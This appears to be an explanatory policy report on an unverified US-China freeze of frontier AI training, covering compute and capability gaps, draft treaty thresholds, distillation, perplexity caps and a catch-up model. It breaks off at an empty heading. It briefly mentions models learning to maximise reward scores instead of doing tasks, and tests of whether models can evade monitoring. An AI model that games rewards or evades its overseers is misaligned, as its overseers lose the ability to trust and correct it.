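# Freezing Frontier AI Training Without Verification

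## What is an AI training freeze, and what makes one unverifiable?

An AI training freeze is an agreement under which states stop training AI systems more capable than the ones they already have. They can keep running existing systems. The freeze applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date. It preserves the gap between the state that is ahead (the leader) and the state behind it (the follower). In 2026 the United States is the leader and China is the follower, and they have no agreed way to check each other's training.

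Two measures describe the distance between such states. The capability gap is the difference in ability between their best AI systems at one moment. The lag is the number of months since the leader's best system was as capable as the follower's is now. People often treat the two as the same, which does little harm while AI advances at a steady pace but a good deal once an agreement changes that pace.

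### The freeze and its neighbours

Suppose a single number could measure the capability of a state's best AI, and the leader is at 100 and the follower at 80. The leader has been gaining 40 points a year, so it passed 80 six months ago. The gap is 20 points and the lag is six months. The table shows where five agreements would leave the two sides after two years.

| Agreement | Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
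|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place | Each side stops at its present ability | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Common ceiling at 100 | Neither side may go above 100 | 100 | 80 to 100 | 20 to 0 |
| Speed limit | Each side may gain 10 points a year | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Reduction | Each side gives up a quarter of its ability | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Closing the gap | The leader waits for the follower or helps it | 100 | 100 | 0 |

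Under the freeze in place, the gap is still 20 points, but the lag has grown from six months to thirty because more time has passed since the leader passed 80. Under the speed limit, the gap is also unchanged, but the leader now needs two years to cover 20 points, so the follower is 24 months behind. A growing lag during a freeze would therefore not be evidence that the leader was pulling away.

A common ceiling sets one limit for everybody. At 100 it stops the leader at once and lets the follower climb; at 120 it restrains neither of them at first. The follower has permission to reach the ceiling and no guarantee of getting there, and one that is short of chips might sit at 85 for years. An agreement to close the gap goes further, since the leader must wait or lend a hand. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, describes a version of this in order to reject it: Washington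 loosens its export controls on chips, China catches up, and the United States hopes that Beijing then keeps its word. (Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden.)

Some proposals that sound like freezes only limit the computing power used for training. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement between the NATO states and China that caps the computing power any party may use to train a system. Finke notes that even a cap below what developers commonly use today would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would keep making systems more capable. A follower below the cap could also scale up to it, so the gap between leader and follower could still change.

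A reduction would be the most demanding option for both sides, because each would have to withdraw or destroy systems it has already trained. A trained model is a file that its holder can copy, so a state would find it very hard to prove that it had given one up.

### Three things that "unverifiable" can mean

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Below, the word refers only to measures that the parties have agreed on, such as inspections and exchanges of data. What a state learns about a rival by its own means, with satellites or spies, is called outside observation. Given this distinction, "unverifiable" covers three situations that call for different answers.

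The worst case is total blindness, in which one side could carry out a breakout (a secret advance beyond the freeze while the other side complies) and the other would see no sign of it until the new system was in use. This is mostly a theoretical limiting case, because large training runs need buildings, power and chips, all of which leave traces. However, a small team improving an algorithm comes fairly close to being invisible.

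In a more realistic scenario, each side can only observe the other from outside. It watches construction sites, follows the chip trade, recruits informants and tests whatever models the other side releases. This evidence is partial. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it draws, but a data centre training a new model looks much like one running existing models for customers.

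In the remaining situation, inspection would work, but either a government refuses it or nobody has built the necessary tools. Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Showing that those chips are not carrying out a large training run is much harder, and the great majority of the methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed need years of research first. One of the more promising is a tamper-resistant processor, attached to each AI chip, that can check what the chip is doing. They thought a version could be designed and tested in less than two years.

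McGuire asserts, without separating these cases, that any AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify. This conflicts less than it seems to with Scher and Thiergart, who assume governments with substantial political will to cooperate. McGuire is judging the Chinese government as it behaves now and expects it to break its commitments anyway. Both views could be right if inspections are workable in theory but China refuses them.

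By default, "a freeze without verification" in this report means one that rests on outside observation alone, which is roughly what the United States and China would have if they signed one tomorrow. This condition applies to the questions of how much rivals can see without inspections and which treaty terms reduce the need for verification. It also applies to most of the record of earlier arms limits, whose parties kept their intelligence services even where they had no inspectors. Other questions involve different conditions. Whether anyone would comply if cheating could not be seen is a question about a freeze with no observation at all. What a freeze would have to cover, and what the two governments have said and done, concern missing or refused inspections. The effect of a freeze on the gap between leader and follower, and the follower's possible gains, are easiest to understand by first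 assuming that both sides comply.

### What moves a state up the scale

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Its more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is more than twenty times as high.

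Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn compute and data into ability. Better algorithms can get much more out of the same chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4, but it scores about 139 on Epoch's capabilities index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. An agreement that counted only chips and operations would have missed most of that advance.

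Diffusion is the spread of the leader's methods and outputs to the follower, whether by publication, imitation, hiring or theft. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model to mimic another model's answers, is the channel that draws the most attention in 2026. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The same technique works on a competitor's answers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that it also gets around the defences that protect the model file, because the copier needs only the responses.

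Because of diffusion, the leader's past work can keep helping the follower advance after the leader has frozen training. A follower that complies with a freeze in place must not use what it could learn from that work, but under a ceiling it may use all of it.

### How far behind China is in months

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index and measures how long ago an American model reached the score of the best Chinese one. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. McGuire and others were citing these estimates when they described a gap of seven to eight months in mid-2026.

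Estimates of China's lag have since fallen and then risen. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* describes the British result more narrowly, as a finding about computer hacking. By late November, an Epoch AI comparison cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article warns that the lag could grow to nine months as American firms block distillation and Washington restricts the renting of chips abroad.

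In early December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also started from a gap of seven months, then added two because Epoch AI dates models by their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two extra months are the writer's personal estimate, but widening the gap seems right. A training freeze would hold both sides at the level of their internal models, where the gap is probably larger than public releases suggest.

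Analysts also disagree about the lag because their methods differ. Models improve in jumps, so a Chinese release rarely matches an earlier American one's score exactly. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare it with the next American model above, the next one below, or a line fitted through all of them, and that the first two choices misstate the lag in opposite directions. Some figures also measure a different gap. Epoch AI found in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by four months. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so readers can easily mistake that figure for the lag between the two countries.

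Percentages are harder still to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap, citing Stanford University's AI Index. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in July, a record low. By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on the index, which puts the Chinese model 28% lower. American companies had released new models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. The three figures come from different scales and do not form a trend. Converting any of them into months requires knowing how fast scores on that scale were rising.

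Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points should correspond to a lag of about seven months. Yet open-weight models in 2026 had an average gap of 8 points and a lag of only four months, which suggests that the frontier was by then moving faster than the longer trend. When the leader accelerates, the same gap in ability means a shorter lag, so a headline about China "catching up" can appear with no change in relative strength. Lag is still the best single measure available, and seven to nine months is a fair estimate for the end of 2026.

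### How far behind China is in computing capacity

The difference in hardware is much larger. Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

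The estimate is an example of outside observation, because Huawei did not open the site to anyone for this purpose. The analysts measured cooling equipment in satellite images, inferred the electrical power it could support, and estimated the number of chips using company disclosures and data on chip supply. They checked the power figure against the site's substation and backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

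Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by ByteDance. The site has 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 11% as many as Colossus 2.

National totals are less certain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by counting chips. A separate estimate based on how much compute Chinese models need was nearly the same, but ChinaTalk claimed confidence only to within an order of magnitude. By October, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Both totals include chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggling adds much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and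 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute depends on whether the analyst counts installed chips or new production. IFP finds that the leading American labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2% of the AI computing power that US firms produce this year, a ratio of fifty to one. IFP estimates an American advantage of 21 to 49 times in compute produced in 2026, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. Production ratios leave out the foreign chips that China has bought, rented or smuggled in, which are a large part of its supply. Installed compute matters most for a freeze starting tomorrow, but production becomes more important if the freeze is meant to last several years.

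ChinaTalk relays IFP's explanation for why a sixteenfold American advantage in compute coexists with a Chinese lag of only seven months. IFP estimates that the compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation shortens it by about half, or 6.5 months. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin and draws on experiments with DeepSeek's R1. New American rules may now reduce China's access to compute as well. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth.

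### Why the question became practical in 2026

During 2026 the case for slowing down moved from campaigners to the companies building the systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing" the frontier, but said democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or projects there would pull ahead. This made the lead, a disputed number of months, a limit on policy. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. A mutual freeze would avoid Amodei's limit because China would stop too. But the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* questions whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would stop while American firms were ahead.

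## What would a freeze have to cover?

Washington and Beijing would have to agree on what a freeze prohibits before they could worry about cheating. Developers have several ways to make an AI system more capable, and only some of them look like training from the outside. They can start a larger training run, use more computing power in the later stages of training, or give a finished model more computing time to answer. They can also find better algorithms or learn from a rival's model. A treaty that blocks one of these methods makes the others more attractive.

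For each route, negotiators would need to know whether they could define it in words that both sides would apply in the same way, how quickly leaving it out would undo the freeze, and how much of it a rival could see without inspections.

### Large training runs

A developer can calculate the compute for a training run before it begins, from the size of the model and the amount of data. This makes large runs the easiest thing to write into a treaty, and the most detailed proposal starts with them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for a coalition under American and Chinese leadership. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and they fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all intellectual tasks, would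 cause human extinction. These are the draft's main limits:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run below the bans | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Any training run | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared facilities, under monitoring |

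People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. For a run in the monitored band, the developer would submit its code and data in advance and could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, so either government could block the other's medium-sized training runs. A companion text, *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It, is more lenient and lets a run go ahead if the international agency neither answers within 30 days nor asks for more time.

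The limit on chips follows from the limits on FLOP. A small undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, would take about a week to reach the monitored band at 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

Much of this would not work without inspectors. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At the same speed per chip as above, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so a banned run of that size would fit in a cluster that a rival might never notice. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100s for nearly four months. A threshold near 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore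 about the lowest that a rival could hope to police just by watching data centres.

### Why the draft sets its limits so low

The ban starts at about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and a run of that size costs around a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the ban limits compute. Its researchers would rather limit ability directly, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, and by then it may be too late.

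Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Developers use formulas called scaling laws, fitted to the results of smaller training runs, to forecast how well a larger model will predict text. These formulas don't give the date or size at which a model could do AI research by itself, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. It also expected that any treaty would take one or two years to come into effect, and that by then the same amount of compute would produce a more capable model.

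Limits below existing levels have some precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

A low limit also makes the treaty work more like a freeze at each side's current level than a common ceiling. At 10²⁴ FLOP, neither side could train a replacement for its best existing model unless algorithms improved. This is partly a side effect, since MIRI's main aim is to prevent superintelligence. MIRI would accept models somewhat better than today's if anyone could say how much better was safe.

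The same amount of training compute produces more capable models every year, which weakens an otherwise strong objection that the limits are too low. People already use models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and no catastrophe has followed. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set its threshold for extra duties on developers at 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed above, sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit several times as high might be just as safe and much less intrusive. MIRI also concedes that clusters of sixteen H100s are probably too small to monitor reliably.

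### How better algorithms erode a compute cap

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every N months, then after t months a fixed cap of C FLOP permits a model that would have needed C × 2^(t/N) FLOP when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year, which makes N about 7.6 months.

The current figure may be lower. MIRI reports that more recent data point to a much faster trend, but gives no number. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If efficiency has sped up by the same factor, N is now about 3.8 months, or a ninefold gain each year. This is a rough extrapolation,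 because METR measured ability, which also depends on how much compute Anthropic used.

| Time since the treaty began | What a 10²⁴ cap permits, in FLOP at starting methods (N = 7.6) | The same (N = 3.8) | Cap needed to hold ability constant (N = 7.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 years | 9 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²² |

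For comparison, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A cap that looks far too strict today would permit roughly that much after a little over two years with the faster erosion, or a little over four with the slower. A cap set at 10²⁶ FLOP from the start would not restrict most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

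The parties could lower the cap every year to compensate, but they would have to lower the chip limit with it. Even at the slower rate, that limit would fall from 16 H100s to less than one after three years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that states could or should monitor them.

Public evidence does not settle the value of N. In November, Anthropic showed investors a chart of its "compute multipliers", where a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company, read the curve as showing efficiency rising ever faster. Omar Khattab of MIT dismissed the chart as empty because its vertical axis has no numbers and a footnote describes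 the points as illustrative. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August. Four to eight months seems a reasonable range for N.

The cap would probably erode more slowly during a real freeze. The past rate reflects the work of thousands of researchers with large budgets for experiments, and some improvements only help in very large runs, which the treaty would ban. But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Even if negotiators plan for a steady trend, they cannot adjust the cap for a discovery that the other side has kept secret.

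### Restricting research

For these reasons, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. Their draft treaty covers research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, on ways to spread a training run across unmonitored sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis would stay unrestricted. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted projects to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. It could revise these categories as the field changed.

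Setting the boundaries is the hard part. The draft restricts training methods that would "significantly increase" a general system's capabilities, but researchers often cannot know whether a method will do that until they try it. A better way to filter medical data, for example, might work equally well on all other data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban but leaves open what the ban should contain. IFP faces the same difficulty with the milder idea of "pacing" AI research. It wants governments to specify which automated research activities carry severe risks and to set thresholds for them, but it lists the choice of activities as an open question.

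The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shows that a state can restrict a broad field of knowledge. It made all information about producing atomic weapons secret by default and let officials decide on exceptions. But the US government was setting rules for its own citizens, whereas a freeze would require two rivals to agree on what to restrict. A joint committee could hardly rule on a new technique without describing it to both of them.

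Research is also very hard to detect. Scher cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for around half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100-equivalents is half the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters, and the total computation, about 10²¹ FLOP, is a tenth of the level at which monitoring begins. So a good deal of past progress could have happened without breaking any of the draft's compute limits.

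It helps a little that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so the people running a secret programme would at some point want a bigger, more visible test. It also helps that few people are critical to progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps several hundred are critical. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. I expect that to hold for companies and universities in a country that enforces the ban, but it offers little reassurance about a government that runs the research itself.

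### Later training and thinking time

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A treaty that covered only pretraining would miss a major source of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason before answering.

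The draft handles this by counting every later stage as training and setting the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for models that predate the treaty. The definition is clear enough, but the limit is harder to choose because researchers know much less about how ability responds to compute in these stages than in pretraining. A rival would also have trouble recognising this later training. Scher and colleagues suggest telling training from ordinary use by the traffic between chips, since training needs much faster connections. But reinforcement learning consists largely of a model producing answers, as it does for customers, so the difference in traffic is probably smaller.

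Thinking time is different again, because the model stays the same and just does more computation before it answers. The draft would restrict research on better ways of using thinking time, but leave the use of existing models largely unrestricted. A treaty could in principle limit the compute per answer, but governments would then be policing millions of ordinary transactions.

The bigger problem is that existing models could speed up AI research during a freeze. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do this much just by running. They warned that once models could, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training. By November 2026, METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A freeze that began now would therefore leave each side with many copies of models that are capable of AI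 research, and the draft's separation of training from use would be much harder to maintain.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Negotiators could easily write a ban on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but they would struggle to define exactly what it covers. The web is full of text that AI models wrote, and any new model will learn from some of it. Dwarkesh (2025), in *What I learned this week*, describes a less obvious way this can happen. A company that sells a coding tool built on someone else's model can record the version of the code that each customer finally accepted, then train its own model to produce that version directly.

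Distilling a frontier model is cheap. Dwarkesh supposes that a trillion tokens (fragments of words) might contain most of what another model could learn from a frontier model, and he prices them at $25 million, though he says he has no idea whether a trillion is the right number. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on that much text would take about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a fifth of the amount the draft bans for new models.

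Unlike secret research, distillation leaves evidence in the records of the leader's companies, which they can search for suspicious customers. The companies can also hide a model's reasoning, but Dwarkesh notes that a customer can ask the model to write its thoughts elsewhere. When a coding agent works on the customer's own computer, the customer can also see its actions.

Distillation mostly helps followers catch up with the leader and does less to advance the frontier. A treaty that aimed only to stop superintelligence could almost ignore it, but a freeze that held all developers at their current capabilities would have to cover it.

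### Limiting capability itself

If a treaty could limit ability directly, it would not matter which route a developer took. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something close to this for AI companies. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their essay calls for limits, which could rise over time, on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as conceding that interpreting such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

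The suggested yardstick is perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it has not seen, expressed as the number of equally likely tokens it is in effect choosing between. Its logarithm is the prediction loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them crosses until monitoring has reached a definite milestone.

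Freezing loss has one advantage over freezing compute, which is that better pretraining algorithms do not weaken the limit. If the limit is a loss of 0.70, a company that learns to reach it with a tenth of the compute still has to stop there. Writing in a personal capacity, a METR employee quoted by thezvi preferred perplexity to compute alone for much the same reason.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that pretraining loss misses too much to restrain frontier AI by itself. IT之家 reports the comparison he made between OpenAI's losses and the scores of the same models on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index:

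| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost identical losses. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task.

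Pachocki had already admitted that the measure misses gains from reasoning, and that companies test on different texts and so cannot easily compare results. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, either. Near that limit, a tiny drop in loss could mean a large gain in ability, so negotiators could not assume that equal reductions in loss were equally safe.

Kaplan's other complaint, that developers can game the measure, seems to me more serious for a treaty between rivals. Under a cap, a developer wants a bad score, which is easy to arrange. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, and Pachocki notes that this is a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. A state could exploit the same effect by leaving one kind of text out of the training data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders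 cannot check OpenAI's figures, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

Kaplan suggests combining tests of finished models, including tests of whether they can evade monitoring, with resident outside auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. He also wants companies to track how much AI is speeding up their research. Most of these measures require access to the developer. Without that access, a rival can test the other side's released models but learns nothing about the unreleased ones.

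### What an unverified freeze could realistically include

Two governments that could not inspect each other could be reasonably confident only about each other's very large training runs, or about a substitute such as the power supply of data centres. They could still promise to stop the rest, but each would rely mainly on the other's word. The ratings below are judgements about a freeze that began at the end of 2026.

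| Object of the freeze | Can a treaty define it? | How fast would it undo the freeze if left out? | Can a rival see it without inspections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Yes, in FLOP | Fast | Often at 10,000 chips or more; doubtful at 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning and other later training | Yes, though the right limit is unclear | Fast: it drove most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 | Poorly; it resembles ordinary use |
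| Extra computation during use | Only with intrusive rules | Moderately, and faster if models do AI research | Hardly at all |
| Research on algorithms | Poorly | A fixed compute cap loses half its force every four to eight months | Hardly at all until someone tests the results at scale |
| Distillation | Partly | Fast for the gap, slowly for the frontier | Partly, through the leader's customer records |
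| Prediction loss | Yes, once both sides agree on a test text | Not a separate route; a loss limit itself leaks through later training and thinking time | No; it depends on the developer's own figures |
| Overall capability | Roughly, through a set of tests | Not a separate route; a limit would cover all of the above | Only for models that the rival can use |

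## What does each kind of freeze do to the gap?

A freeze that stops large training runs but leaves out research or distillation still lets both sides advance, and not necessarily at the same speed. Whether the follower gains on the leader then depends on where its progress comes from. A follower with strong research of its own keeps going when the leader stops, while one that mostly copies soon runs short of things to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model around this difference. (Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University.)

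### Two sources of progress

The simplest version of the model needs only a few quantities. G is the capability gap, which is 20 points if the leader is at 100 and the follower at 80, as in the earlier example. The follower's own research adds *a* points a month, whatever the leader does. Diffusion adds δG points a month, where δ (delta) is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by using the leader's methods and outputs. The follower's total speed is therefore:

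a + δG

Diffusion depends on the size of the gap because the follower can only copy what it does not already have. When the leader is far ahead, almost all of its work is useful to the follower. As the follower catches up, δ stays the same, but it is a share of a shrinking gap, so the follower gains less from copying.

The last quantity, u = δG/a, is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when an agreement begins. If u is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress.

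### If only the leader stops

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed, a + δG. Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(−δt) equals 1/(1 + u). Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

To compare this with the lag, suppose the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt. Both were then moving at a + δG₀ points a month, so the lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves a formula that depends only on u:

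T* / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Without diffusion, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 1, so a follower six months behind needs six months to catch up. The ratio rises as diffusion becomes more important. For u = 3.9, it is 4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9, or about 2, so a follower six months behind needs about twelve months.

On the 100-point scale, the leader was gaining 40 points a year, or 3.3 a month. A follower that kept pace with u = 3.9 was getting about 0.7 points a month from its own research and 2.7 from diffusion, which makes δ about 13% a month. After the leader stops, the model gives this path:

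| Months since the leader stopped | Gap in points | Follower's speed, points a month | Part of that speed due to diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The follower covers nearly 14 of the 20 points in the first six months and needs another six months for the rest. If it then keeps going, it passes the leader, but only as fast as its own research allows.

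Gan's full model adds computing power that doubles every six months and AI systems that make research more productive as they improve. The catch-up time in this model is still twelve months, with δ at 10.6% a month. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which is roughly how Gan represents chip controls, extends it to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion, for instance through better security at the leader's companies, extends it to 14.9 months. A chip shortage slows the follower most at the end, when there is little left to copy.

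### If the leader slows down instead

Let the leader continue at ν (nu) points a month. The gap now changes at ν − a − δG, and it settles where these terms balance:

G* = (ν − a) / δ

If ν is at least as large as *a*, the follower never overtakes the leader. If the leader moves more slowly than the follower's own research, G* is negative, and the follower eventually passes the leader unless the leader reaches a final goal first.

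In the numerical example, the follower gains about 8 points a year from its own research. A leader that slowed from 40 points a year to 20 would stay ahead, with the gap settling at 7.4 points. But if it later had to stop altogether, the follower would catch up in under seven months, compared with twelve if the leader had stopped at the outset. A leader that slowed to 5 points a year would lose its lead after about 18 months.

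In the full model, the leader can keep its lead while spending only 0.86% of its computing power on capability research, down from 50% at full speed. This result follows from assuming that research speed grows with the square root of compute, and that the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when both are equally capable. A leader that went this low would have almost no time to react to a surprise, because the follower would be just behind it.

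When the leader slows down, the follower also slows because it has less to learn from. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) uses this as an argument for American restraint even without China's participation. The forecasting group adds that American companies could use the time to protect their models against theft. Gan's equation leaves out theft, but a stolen model file could close most of the gap in one step, however large the gap was.

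### How the wording changes the outcome

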